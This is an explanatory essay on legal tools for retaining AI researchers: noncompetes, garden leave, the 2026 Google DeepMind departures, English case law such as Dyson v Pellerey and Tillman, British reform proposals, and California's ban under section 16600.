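# Noncompetes, security clearances and other legal tools for retaining AI researchers

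## What it means in law to hold on to a researcher

Employers and governments use law to keep skilled staff, or at least what those staff know. They limit where a person may work next and what she may disclose, they make part of her pay depend on staying, and some states stop her from leaving the country. In artificial intelligence, these limits fall on few people. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that few people have ever trained one of the most capable models or know from practice how to improve one.

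### The market in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, lost several members of that group. John Jumper left after nearly nine years to join Anthropic, a rival AI company. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported the move on 19 June, a day after Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper. Google's shares fell more than 5% the next Monday, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026).

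On 5 August Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, was leaving to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, noticed the same day that the website of the new company, Discovery Loop, listed two more founders: Quoc Le, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, and Oriol Vinyals, a Gemini co-lead. The company had no staff or office at the time. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, wrote that by 2 December it had a team of 43 and $1.2 billion from investors. Alphabet, Google's parent, was one of the investors.

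Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly met Dean and the others several times to persuade them to stay, according to Liu (2026), in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. When that failed, Google bought a stake in their startup and agreed to supply it with cloud computing. Google had also been giving some DeepMind researchers stock options that became theirs sooner than usual, and a DeepMind engineer described large retention bonuses to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. All of these were offers that the recipients could refuse.

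Several researchers left, and not always for money. Staff told Nolan about the appeal of rivals' pay and of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, but also about burnout and frustration at being behind. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that pay explained his move and thought Jumper saw better science at Anthropic, in which case a larger bonus would not have kept him.

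Zeki Data, a British company that tracks leading AI scientists, followed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information it compiled in August 2026. It excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. By its figures, which Nolan published, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the count, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind.

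DeepMind was still growing, and a company's ratio of hires to exits can fall because it slows its hiring, even if staff are no keener to leave. A laboratory that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 1,200 and 2 to 1 if it hires 200. The same problem affects the comparison with Anthropic, at 22 to 1 in 2025, and OpenAI, at 5.7 to 1, because both were expanding far faster than DeepMind from a smaller base. The third quarter of 2026 had not ended when Zeki gathered its data, and a count from public information may miss people. The leavers' destinations are more useful evidence here, because about three in five went to just three competitors, where their experience would be directly useful.

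Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, denied that it was losing its hold on talent. "We win our fair share of the top talent," he said in an on-stage interview in June (Albergotti, 2026, *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*). Albergotti thinks such departures do more harm to publicity than to operations, since the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from brilliant new graduates than from an executive who made discoveries years ago. He may be right about who will have the next idea, but a competitor that hires a senior Gemini researcher also gets someone who knows how Google built its current models.

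### The freedom to quit

Jumper and Dean needed nobody's permission to resign, even if their contracts restricted what they could do afterwards. An employee can ordinarily quit by giving the notice her contract requires, and most American employees don't have to give any. If she leaves before the notice period ends, her employer may be able to claim damages, but it cannot get a court order forcing her to return to work.

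An employer trying to keep a researcher would want an order for specific performance, in which a court tells a party to carry out the contract instead of paying for the breach. Courts often grant such orders for sales of land but almost never for personal service, partly because a judge has no good way to check whether an unwilling person is working properly. Courts are also concerned about liberty. Anyone who defies a court order risks punishment for contempt, including prison, so an order to do a job would amount to work under threat of jail. In Britain, the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 bars courts from compelling an employee to work, either by ordering performance of the contract or by forbidding its breach.

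Courts have been more willing to forbid people to work elsewhere than to order them to work. The leading case is *Lumley v Wagner* (1852). Johanna Wagner had agreed to sing at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre two nights a week for three months, and to sing nowhere else during that time. Frederick Gye, who ran the rival house at Covent Garden, offered her more money. Lumley sued, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord St Leonards, upheld an injunction forbidding her to sing elsewhere. He said he had "not the means of compelling her to sing" but could hold her to her promise not to sing for others.

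The judge's distinction is less clear than it looks, because he denied doing indirectly what he could not do directly, yet also hoped that the injunction might lead Wagner to keep her engagement. The American scholar Samuel Williston wrote in *Sec 1447 Lumley V Wagner*, part of his treatise on contracts, that the decision broke two principles lawyers had generally taken as settled, one of them against enforcing only part of a contract.

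The ban puts more pressure on a person who has fewer other ways to earn a living. In 1936 the High Court in London restrained the actress Bette Davis from making films for anyone but Warner Brothers while her contract ran. The judge reasoned that she could support herself in some other line of work, so the order might tempt her back to the studio but would not force her. In *Whitwood Chemical Co v Hardman* (1891), a case much closer to an AI researcher's, the court refused to stop a chemical company's works manager, a manufacturing chemist on a ten-year contract, from working elsewhere. Lord Justice Lindley said that under such an order "the man must either be idle, or specifically perform the agreement". After *Whitwood*, according to Williston in *Sec 1449 In England Only Express Negative Promises Are Enforced*, English judges granted these injunctions only to enforce promises that were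 negative in substance, such as an express promise not to work for others, and not to enforce a general promise to serve one employer.

Lindley's objection is stronger the more specialised the worker. A person whose main skill is training very large models has only a few possible employers, and an order that bars them from working for all but one comes close to an order to stay. Wagner's promise covered the three months for which Lumley was engaging her. A clause that takes effect after the job ends puts less pressure on the worker to stay, but it may leave the worker without pay, and courts test it by different rules.

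Lumley also sued Gye for luring his singer away, and in *Lumley v Gye* (1853) the court held that someone who induces another person to break a contract can owe damages. An AI company risks this liability if it persuades a researcher to quit partway through a fixed term. Recruiting a researcher who gives proper notice before leaving does not carry this risk, unless the company's offer leads her to break some other promise.

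In the United States, the refusal to compel work also has a constitutional basis. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, prohibits "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. Coerced labour can be involuntary servitude even if it is well paid. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), Alonzo Bailey had taken an advance on his wages and then left the job, which an Alabama law in effect made a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the law because the threat of prosecution forced people to work off their debts. An employer may still sue a researcher for a signing bonus that she agreed to repay if she left early, but a state may not jail her for leaving without repaying it.

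Governments have some legal powers to compel work that employers lack. Malaysia's constitution prohibits forced labour but lets Parliament provide for compulsory service for national purposes, and the US Supreme Court held in 1918 that military conscription is not involuntary servitude. A state that wanted a scientist's labour could therefore try to draft her.

### Four things a legal tool can act on

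An employer cannot force a researcher to keep working, so each legal tool for retaining her limits her next job, the use of her knowledge, her money or her ability to cross a border.

The most direct legal way to retain a researcher is to restrict which job they can take next. A noncompete clause, which DeepMind has used in Britain, bars a worker from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after leaving. Garden leave keeps a departing worker employed and paid but away from work, usually through the notice period. Under a no-poach agreement, employers promise not to recruit or hire each other's staff. Some states also prohibit people who have done sensitive work from taking jobs with foreign governments or companies.

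Other tools leave a researcher free to change jobs but restrict what she may pass on. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. In a confidentiality agreement, the worker promises not to disclose or use the employer's secret information. A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information, and it brings duties of secrecy that outlast the job. Restricted Data, the US legal category for nuclear weapons information, is secret from the moment it is created, no matter who produces it. The deemed export rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

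Employers can use money to make leaving expensive. Promised shares vest, or become the researcher's own, on a schedule, and if she leaves early she gives up those that haven't vested. Repayment terms require her to return money she already has if she leaves. A rival employer can undercut both by calculating what she would lose and paying it.

A state can keep a researcher in the country by holding her passport or by issuing an exit ban, an order that stops a named person from leaving. A rival can't pay to have either restriction lifted, but neither stops her from joining a competitor in the same city.

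### Knowledge that leaves with the person

A noncompete clause controls the job by limiting where a researcher can work, while a confidentiality agreement controls knowledge by limiting what she can disclose in a new job. The distinction is clear on paper, but it is blurred by tacit knowledge, the know-how a person holds in experience and judgement rather than in documents.

Suppose a team spends a year looking for a way to train a model to carry out long tasks. It tries twenty approaches and eighteen fail, some only after weeks of expensive computing, because they had looked promising in small tests. The written record mostly covers the two that worked, but a researcher who was there all year also remembers the failures and has a feel for which early warning signs to take seriously. She then leaves for a competitor and takes no files. When a new colleague proposes one of the failed approaches,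 she says she wouldn't bother. That saves the competitor several weeks of computing, and she may not have noticed that she was drawing on her old employer's work.

A confidentiality agreement might cover that remark. But the old employer will probably never hear of it, and if it did, it would have trouble proving that she was drawing on its experiments rather than general good sense. The promise is also hard to keep, because she cannot forget which training methods fail when she chooses among them. The old employer therefore has a reason to ask a court to bar her from the new job. Lawyers call its argument inevitable disclosure, meaning that she cannot do the job without using the old employer's secrets. Someone who promised only to keep secrets could then be bound as if she had signed a noncompete clause. The two kinds of agreement also overlap because employers often defend noncompete clauses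 as a way to protect secrets.

Controls on written knowledge may even push researchers out. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter review of its research papers and a six-month embargo on some that it considered strategically sensitive. Zeki's researchers told Nolan that the policy may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions for scientists. Their evidence is largely that hiring and retention worsened at about the same time, which could easily have had other causes. Still, an embargo doesn't stop researchers from leaving, and if it helps drive one to a competitor, the laboratory loses that person's experience even though it has protected the paper.

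### A project run by several states

An international AI project is a single programme that several states run jointly to develop the most capable AI systems. Its staff would probably come from many countries, and some would expect to go back to companies or national laboratories that compete with it. Whether their employer is an international organisation, a government agency or a company would affect which courts could hear a dispute with them. Member states would want to know which of the four kinds of control could lawfully bind these people after they leave, and whether those controls would keep what they know from rival projects.

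## Noncompete clauses and garden leave in Britain

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so many of the people who build Gemini work under English employment law. English judges presume that a noncompete clause is void, but they will enforce one that an employer has drafted narrowly enough.

### How a court tests a noncompete

English judges were hostile to noncompetes as early as 1414, when a plaintiff sued John Dyer, a dyer, over a promise not to work at his trade for six months. The judge swore that if the plaintiff were in court "he would go to prison until he paid a fine to the King". Lord Wilson retold the case in *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd* (2019), a Supreme Court decision on noncompetes, and described how later judges relaxed the rule. An absolute ban hurt trade, because the buyer of a shop had no protection if the seller opened another next door. In 1711 a court held a London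 baker to his promise not to bake elsewhere in Holborn for five years after he passed on his lease there. Judges still presumed that a restraint was bad, but the person relying on it could now rebut this by showing that it was reasonable.

In *Nordenfelt v Maxim Nordenfelt* (1894), an arms manufacturer had promised the company that took over his business not to make guns or ammunition anywhere in the world for 25 years. The House of Lords, then the highest court, enforced the promise because commerce had become international and the company needed that much protection. Lord Macnaghten said that a restraint is void unless it is reasonable in the interests of both parties and of the public.

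Courts protect employees from noncompetes more than they protect people who sell a business, because the buyer has paid for the seller's goodwill. In *Herbert Morris Ltd v Saxelby* (1916), the House of Lords refused to enforce a seven-year noncompete against an engineer who had worked for a maker of lifting machinery. Lord Shaw wrote of a worker's aptitudes and dexterity that "they are his own property; they are himself". The Lords held that an employer may protect its trade secrets and customer connections, but may not stop a former employee from competing just because he learned his skills on the job.

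Mr Justice Snowden's judgment in *Dyson Technology Ltd v Pellerey* (2015) applies the modern test to someone in much the same position as an AI researcher. Pierre Pellerey designed motors for vacuum cleaners at Dyson. In March 2015 he accepted a job at Tesla that depended on a visa, without telling Dyson. Two months later Dyson moved him to a secret project to build an electric car. He worked on it for less than three weeks before Tesla offered him a post in Europe instead, and he resigned on 15 June. His contract barred him for twelve months from competing in any business similar to one he had been involved in at Dyson, and Dyson sued to stop him from joining Tesla.

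Pellerey argued that he could not be competing with Dyson because it was years from selling a car, but the judge read "business" in the clause to include research on a product not yet on sale. Courts give such clauses their ordinary meaning and won't narrow one to help an employer unless the words can realistically have the narrower meaning.

Dyson then had to show a legitimate interest, and it had one in its unpublished research. The judge assessed that interest as of 2013, when Pellerey signed his contract, by asking what secrets the job was likely to expose him to. Neither side had an electric car in mind then, but both could expect a research engineer to learn about unreleased products.

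The clause also had to be no wider than that interest required. Pellerey's barrister called twelve months arbitrary, since Dyson's plans would still be secret when they ended. The judge answered that a year's delay still had value to Dyson, and that it would be illogical to allow no restraint just because a secret was long-lived. He accepted a worldwide ban because Dyson's products sold in 65 countries and a rival could use the information wherever Pellerey worked. The clause covered only businesses in which Pellerey had been involved, and only jobs in which he would be competing, so it would have allowed him to work in Tesla's human resources department, for example.

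A judge can refuse an injunction even when the clause is valid, if the employee shows good reason. The judge, Snowden, found Pellerey honest and accepted that he did not mean to pass anything on. Pellerey conceded that talking to Tesla's engineers would bring details of his Dyson work to mind, but "wouldn't agree that they would pop out of my mouth". Snowden thought nobody could be sure they wouldn't. While applying to Tesla, Pellerey had already disclosed the speed of an unreleased Dyson motor without considering whether it was secret. The injunction barred him from working for Tesla until 15 June 2016, or until Dyson gave up on the car if that came sooner.

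This is hard to reconcile with *Herbert Morris*. Skill belongs to the worker, but a noncompete stops her from using her skill as well as the employer's secrets. Judges accept this because the two are difficult to separate, and because an employer can't monitor what a former employee says in a new job. For example, a researcher might remember eighteen failed training methods. The list is probably a secret that her old employer could protect, while her feel for early warning signs is closer to what Lord Shaw called skill. A noncompete stops her from using either at a competitor.

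An employer whose noncompete is broader than it needs can lose the whole clause. Tillman, a senior executive recruiter, had promised that for six months after leaving she would not "engage or be concerned or interested" in a competing business. The word "interested" barred her from owning even a few shares in one, which was more than her employer needed, and the Court of Appeal threw out the entire clause. The Supreme Court deleted "or interested" and upheld the rest. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Tillman v Egon Zehnder Ltd* (2019), a judge may delete words if nothing else in the clause has to change, if the worker still gets something in return for her promises, and if the deletion makes no major difference to the overall effect of the restraints. This can save a clumsily drafted clause but not a ban that is too long, because a judge can't change "twenty-four months" to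 "six".

### Garden leave

A researcher on garden leave stays home on full pay but remains an employee, so she still owes her employer loyalty and can't work for a competitor. A noncompete takes effect after the job ends. English law doesn't require the former employer to pay her during that period, although a contract may.

The salary makes garden leave easier to enforce. An employer that asks for an injunction seeks much the same order as Lumley obtained against Johanna Wagner. The usual objection, that the order would force the worker to go back or starve, is much weaker if she is still being paid. In *Evening Standard v Henderson* (1987), a newspaper production manager who owed a year's notice gave two months' notice and tried to join a rival paper. The Court of Appeal stopped him after his employer undertook to keep paying him without insisting that he work.

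An employer can't always put an employee on garden leave. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), the Court of Appeal decided that a specialist betting dealer was entitled to do his job as well as be paid, so his employer needed an express term in his contract to stop him working. An AI researcher whose skills go stale without access to large models could make the same argument, so careful employers write garden leave into the contract. Courts can also order garden leave for less than the full notice period if the employer doesn't need all of it.

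Many contracts contain both garden leave and a noncompete. A researcher with six months' notice and a twelve-month noncompete could spend six months at home on full pay, followed by a year in which she may not join a competitor and may have no income. A set-off subtracts the time on garden leave from the noncompete, which would cut her total from eighteen months to twelve. Dyson's contract did this by counting the noncompete period from the day the company told an employee to stay away, if that came before the job ended.

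If a contract has no set-off clause, judges don't automatically subtract time spent on garden leave from the noncompete. In *Credit Suisse v Armstrong* (1996), the Court of Appeal enforced six-month covenants in full against staff who had already spent six months on garden leave. It added that a court might refuse any further restraint after a very long leave. Leaving out a set-off is also a risk for the employer, because a judge may consider the garden leave when deciding whether the noncompete is reasonable.

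### DeepMind's reported terms

Business Insider published the main account of DeepMind's contracts in April 2025, based on four former employees. They said that six-month noncompetes were common for people working on Gemini and that some senior researchers had a year. HR Grapevine's summary, *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025), said that former staff had received up to a year's salary while their contracts kept them from joining rivals. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* repeated one former employee's complaint: "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year? That's forever in AI." Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes selectively to protect its legitimate interests, the term an English court would use.

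Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, had attacked the contracts on X a month earlier. He wrote that every week someone at DeepMind contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape "your notice periods and noncompetes", and he told staff not to sign such terms. Microsoft recruits from the same small group of people, so it would gain if DeepMind dropped the restrictions. He mentioned notice periods and noncompetes separately, whereas much of the press coverage conflated them.

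HR Grapevine's headline used the phrase "paid leave" above an article about noncompete clauses, while TechRepublic called the year "garden leave". Futurism's *Salad Days* described two separate restrictions, with pay during garden leave but not during the noncompete, which conflicts with reports of people drawing a salary while bound by a noncompete. The contracts aren't public, so it isn't clear whether DeepMind puts people on garden leave through a very long notice period, pays them voluntarily under a noncompete after they leave, or does one after the other. A researcher on garden leave is still a Google employee and can't start building her own company, whereas one under a paid noncompete has left and can start a company immediately as long as it doesn't compete with Google.

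The departures of 2026 don't settle the matter. In January Fortune (2026) reported that David Silver, who co-wrote the first Gemini paper, had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. According to a later Fortune article, a friend had helped him get the company running, and Silver became a director only that month, after he had officially left DeepMind. This is consistent with his avoiding outside business until his employment ended. But he then openly ran a new AI laboratory, so either no long noncompete applied to him, Google chose not to enforce one, or time on garden leave had already used it up.

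Jeff Dean's quick start at his new company is weak evidence about British practice. He worked in California, where the law voids noncompetes, and Alphabet, as an investor in the new company, could have waived any restriction. Jumper's announcement in June is also weak evidence, because people on garden leave can announce a new job months before they start it.

### A Gemini researcher who wants to leave

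Suppose a researcher joined DeepMind in London in 2022 as a junior engineer and now leads part of Gemini's training. Her contract has a twelve-month noncompete. She resigns to join a fifteen-person London startup that trains its own large models.

Google's lawyers write to her, and the startup has to decide whether to back her. Tesla agreed to cover Pellerey's legal costs, but many disputes would end at this stage because a small company may not be able to afford that, and the loser generally pays most of the winner's costs as well.

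If she contests the clause, she won't win just because the startup has no product, since two companies can compete while both are still doing research. She would have a better argument if the startup built software for hospitals and her clause covered only work like her own. She might also win if Google had drafted the clause to cover any company that uses AI. Such a clause would cover much of the economy, and a judge could enforce it only if deleting a few words left a reasonable restriction.

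Google should have little trouble showing that she knows valuable secrets. But the court judges whether the clause was reasonable when she signed it in 2022, and a twelve-month ban that suits the leader of a training team may have been excessive for a junior engineer. Tillman's employer had the same difficulty because she rose to joint global head of her practice while still under her 2003 contract. Google could avoid this problem by having staff sign new terms when it promotes them.

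Her best argument is probably that the ban would outlast the secrets it protects. Snowden said that if both sides could foresee a secret lasting only briefly, a longer restraint would probably be unreasonable. Training methods can go out of date or become public within months, which suggests that a twelve-month ban on an AI researcher is harder to defend than one on a motor designer. Google would answer that its research plans and record of failures stay useful for longer, and that even a short head start is valuable in a fast-moving field. An employer could still win a twelve-month ban, as Dyson did against engineers in 2005 and 2015, but six months would be much safer.

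If the clause is valid, the researcher can still ask the judge to refuse an injunction. Pellerey pleaded hardship, and the judge replied that a good engineer could find work in another industry. That may be less true of someone whose main skill is training very large models. But if Google is paying her salary, the only hardship she can claim is damage to her career.

The time litigation takes also favours Google. Pellerey resigned in June and got his judgment in late October, after an expedited trial. The Court of Appeal released Tillman from her six-month clause nine days before it was due to expire on 30 July 2017, and the Supreme Court restored the injunction two years later, when it could no longer affect her. A startup that needs a researcher quickly may hire someone else before her case is decided, even if she would have won.

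If the offer came from a laboratory in San Francisco, a worldwide clause would still cover the job, and an English judge could order her not to take it. But California won't enforce noncompetes, so Google would want to get the order while she still had a home or savings in England. Once she had moved with no plans to return, the threat of punishment for contempt would mean little to her. She would need a visa first, which can take a while and could be refused. Tesla moved Pellerey's job to Europe because his American visa application looked likely to fail. If the laboratory offered her a job in its London office in the meantime, she would be in the same legal position as with the startup.

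### The campaign to change the law

British governments have repeatedly changed their position on noncompetes over the past decade. In 2016 ministers concluded that such restrictions were valuable to employers and did not unfairly stop people from finding work, according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*. They consulted on reform in 2020 and announced a three-month limit in May 2023, but never enacted it.

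The Labour government reopened the question in November 2025 with the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). It estimated that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically for around six months. Few of them will ever go to court over it, but in a government poll about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce such a clause, so even a clause that a court would throw out can keep people in their jobs. The department asked for views on five main options, which would have very different effects on the Gemini researcher.

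| Option | Effect on a highly paid researcher with a twelve-month clause |
|---|---|
| Three-month limit for everyone | She waits three months at most |
| Limit that depends on the employer's size, such as three months for large companies and six for small ones | She waits three months if she leaves Google, but up to six if she later leaves a startup |
| Complete ban | She can leave for a competitor once her notice ends |
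| Ban below a salary threshold | No change, because she earns too much |
| Ban below a threshold, with a three-month limit above it | She waits three months at most |

The highest salary threshold that the Department for Business and Trade mentioned was £125,140, where the top rate of income tax begins. The department acknowledged that a threshold alone would do less for innovation because it would leave out highly skilled workers. It named technology and AI as sectors where it had heard that noncompetes hold back competition. France, Germany and Italy instead make employers pay workers during a noncompete. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that such a requirement was not among the headline options and that the previous government had considered and rejected it in 2023.

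In February 2026 the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, backed the combined option in its response to the *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*. It called noncompetes a blunt tool but did not recommend a complete ban. It thought the case for them was stronger in some well-paid jobs, where workers can bargain over terms and can better afford a gap between jobs. However, 90% of surveyed employees who knew about their clause before signing had not negotiated it. An AI researcher with offers from three laboratories is better placed to bargain than most of those employees. Lord Wilson said in *Tillman* that senior staff may negotiate "on nearly an equal footing" with their employers, as quoted in RPC's *Sharpen your blue pencil*.

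In September 2026, Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter signed by 20 founders. The letter called for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). British startups and investors also complained that California's refusal to enforce noncompetes put them at a disadvantage.

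The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, responded in a speech in Manchester on 9 October. He said he would legislate to stop noncompetes from getting in the way when promising startups and growing companies try to hire (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, reporting from the official transcript). He also promised to protect workers in the "everyday economy" and to bring forward options on other restrictive practices. He gave no timetable and did not promise a complete ban, although Tech.eu's headline was *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026). If Parliament follows his wording closely, a DeepMind researcher might be free to join a small London company at once but still have to wait before joining OpenAI's London office.

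Financial firms objected quickly. TheCityUK, which represents large financial and professional companies, accepted the case for reform but warned Ingham against a single rule for every industry. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026), Mark Callaghan, an employment lawyer at Littler, said many City employers see noncompetes as essential to stop key people from leaving quickly with relationships, knowledge and strategy. Case law already limits unreasonable clauses, as David Palmer of Addleshaw Goddard pointed out, but it does little for a worker who can't afford to go to court.

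Ward-Brennan's headline predicted that firms would "just ramp up gardening leave". The Department for Business and Trade had foreseen this and considered it a possible benefit, because workers are paid during garden leave. The Competition and Markets Authority also listed garden leave among the more targeted alternatives to noncompetes. Garden leave makes sense as an alternative if the main harm is lost income. But the founders complained about lost time, and a startup waits just as long for a researcher whether or not Google pays her in the meantime.

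Google can easily afford a year's salary for a few dozen people. But it can't lengthen an existing notice period without the employee's agreement, so the switch would probably be slow for current staff and quick for new hires. A court also might not enforce the whole year. Ministers may restrict long notice periods as well. Lyon (2026), in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*, reported that the government was expected to act on them, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed after the speech that it would look at them.

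*Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026), published on the day of the speech, noted that the government clearly intended to act but had not said what it would do. The Budget at the end of October gave employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Until Parliament passes an Act, a researcher who wants to leave DeepMind for a competitor still has to rely on the test that Pellerey failed.

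## California's ban and the failed federal rule

California voids almost all noncompetes between employers and workers, however reasonable they are. A researcher at Google's headquarters there can leave for a competitor without arguing about whether a noncompete is reasonable, but a colleague doing the same job at Google DeepMind in London may have to. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters in California, so its law covers much of the small group of people who build the most capable models. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to impose a similar ban on the whole country, but a court in Texas stopped it.

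### Section 16600

Most American states inherited some version of the English reasonableness test. California rejected it in 1872, when the Legislature enacted a Civil Code with a general rule against restraints on work, according to *Bosley v. Abramson*, an appeal decision. That rule, now *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, voids any contract that keeps a person from working in a lawful occupation or running a lawful business. The contract is void only "to that extent", so its other terms survive, such as a researcher's promise to keep her employer's secrets.

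Federal judges in California once read the section less strictly, enforcing clauses that barred people from only a small part of their field. Many employers responded by writing limited clauses into their contracts, as Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had signed a contract with such a clause. For 18 months after leaving, he could not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served at Andersen, but he could work for anyone else.

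Arthur Andersen argued that "restrain" in the statute meant "prohibit", so the statute voided only contracts that shut a person out of a profession completely, according to a summary by the lawyer James Kachmar. The California Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008) and left only the exceptions written into the statute. A noncompete is void if it restrains an employee in any way from working for another employer, according to a note on the case by GMSR, the law firm that represented Edwards.

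If a San Francisco laboratory has a researcher promise not to train language models for any of three named competitors for three months after she leaves, the promise is void under California law. An English judge would probably enforce it, because the restriction is short and covers only her own kind of work.

### When a founder sells

The main exception, section 16601, allows an owner who sells a company's goodwill, or all of their shares in it, to promise the buyer not to carry on a similar business. The promise can cover only the area where the company did business and lasts only while the buyer keeps that business going. Similar exceptions apply when someone leaves a partnership or a limited liability company.

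California's ban on noncompetes has an exception for people who sell a business, which matters to AI founders because many of them end up selling to a larger company. Suppose three researchers start a company in San Francisco, build a model that customers use all over the United States, and sell all their shares to a big laboratory. The buyer has paid for the business's customers and reputation, which the founders could quickly win back by opening a new company nearby. The buyer can therefore hold them to a noncompete that would have been void if they had only been its employees. The statute sets no maximum number of years for such a noncompete.

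The buyer would have more trouble binding an engineer who owned a tiny fraction of the startup, because courts check whether the sale was just a way around the ban. In *Bosley*, a medical group required a doctor to buy some of its shares and agree to sell them back when he left. The court treated this as a device to stop him from opening a competing practice and refused to enforce his noncompete.

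The exception also requires a sale. If a large company hires the founders and licenses their software but doesn't buy their shares, it probably can't rely on section 16601 to enforce a noncompete. A company that chooses this structure, perhaps to avoid a merger review, gives up one of the few legal ways in California to keep a founder from leaving to compete.

### The 2024 additions

California passed two laws in 2023 to stop employers from using or enforcing void clauses, and both took effect on 1 January 2024.

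The first, Assembly Bill 1076, wrote the *Edwards* decision into section 16600, which now voids employment noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored". The bill also made it unlawful to include one in an employment contract. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to notify certain current and former staff whose contracts contained void terms, according to Cooley's *Immediate Obligations for Employers With Noncompete, Customer Nonsolicitation Provisions for California Employees* (2024). Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, according to Vaquill AI's guide to the statute (2026). An AI company with thousands of offending contracts could therefore face millions of dollars in penalties.

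The second law, Senate Bill 699, targeted employers in other states. In findings quoted by Proskauer, legislators wrote that the market for talent had become national and that companies elsewhere were trying to prevent California employers from hiring their former staff. The bill created section 16600.5, which makes a void noncompete unenforceable regardless of where and when the worker signed it. An employer may not try to enforce one, even against someone who worked outside California. If it does, the worker can sue for damages, an injunction and legal fees.

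Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law* described three ways to read the law. It could protect people who now live or work in California from noncompetes they signed elsewhere. It could also prevent companies based in California from using noncompetes with staff anywhere, which might free Google's researchers in London. The least common reading would let anyone use the law, even if neither the worker nor the employer was in the state.

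Federal judges in California have been wary of the two broader readings. Bowser, a Tennessee resident, sued his California-based employer in California, and the judge transferred the case to Tennessee, where Bowser had lived, worked and signed his contract. Poer, a Nevada-based worker, asked a California court to stop his Maryland-based employer from enforcing his covenants. The judge refused because Poer was not a Californian, and added that the statute seemed to assume a California-based employer. That remark might help a DeepMind researcher who stays in London invoke the statute, but *Bowser* suggests that a judge would send her case to England.

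California also restricts contract terms that decide where a dispute is heard and under which law. In 2016 the Legislature passed section 925 of the Labor Code, which "dramatically reduces the reach of forum-selection clauses", according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). An employer can't require someone who mainly lives and works in California to take a dispute that arises there to another state's courts, or to give up the protection of California law.

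Section 925 has two gaps that matter to AI researchers. It doesn't protect a person who lived and worked elsewhere throughout the old job, even if she moves to California the day after she leaves. It also doesn't cover employees whose own lawyers negotiated the term. A senior researcher negotiating a package worth millions of dollars may well have a lawyer, and so could lose a protection that a junior colleague keeps.

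### A researcher who moves to San Francisco

Suppose a researcher lives in Boston and works for an AI company there. Her contract has a one-year noncompete and a clause choosing Massachusetts law. She resigns to join a competitor in San Francisco. She could ask a California court to declare the noncompete void while her old employer sues in Massachusetts to enforce it, and neither court would have to wait for the other.

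Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, tried this in 2024. On 1 February he resigned to join a competitor's office in Los Angeles and filed suit in California, according to *Beating the Odds* (2024) by WilmerHale, a law firm that represented DraftKings. The company sued him in Massachusetts, where a federal judge applied Massachusetts law and barred him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year.

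Hermalyn appealed and lost. The First Circuit explained in *DraftKings Inc. v. Hermalyn* (2024) that a Massachusetts court normally respects the parties' choice of law. To overcome that choice, Hermalyn had to show that enforcing the clause would violate a fundamental policy of California, that California had a "materially greater interest" in the question than Massachusetts, and that California law would have applied if the contract had not chosen any. The court considered only the second requirement, because he did not meet it.

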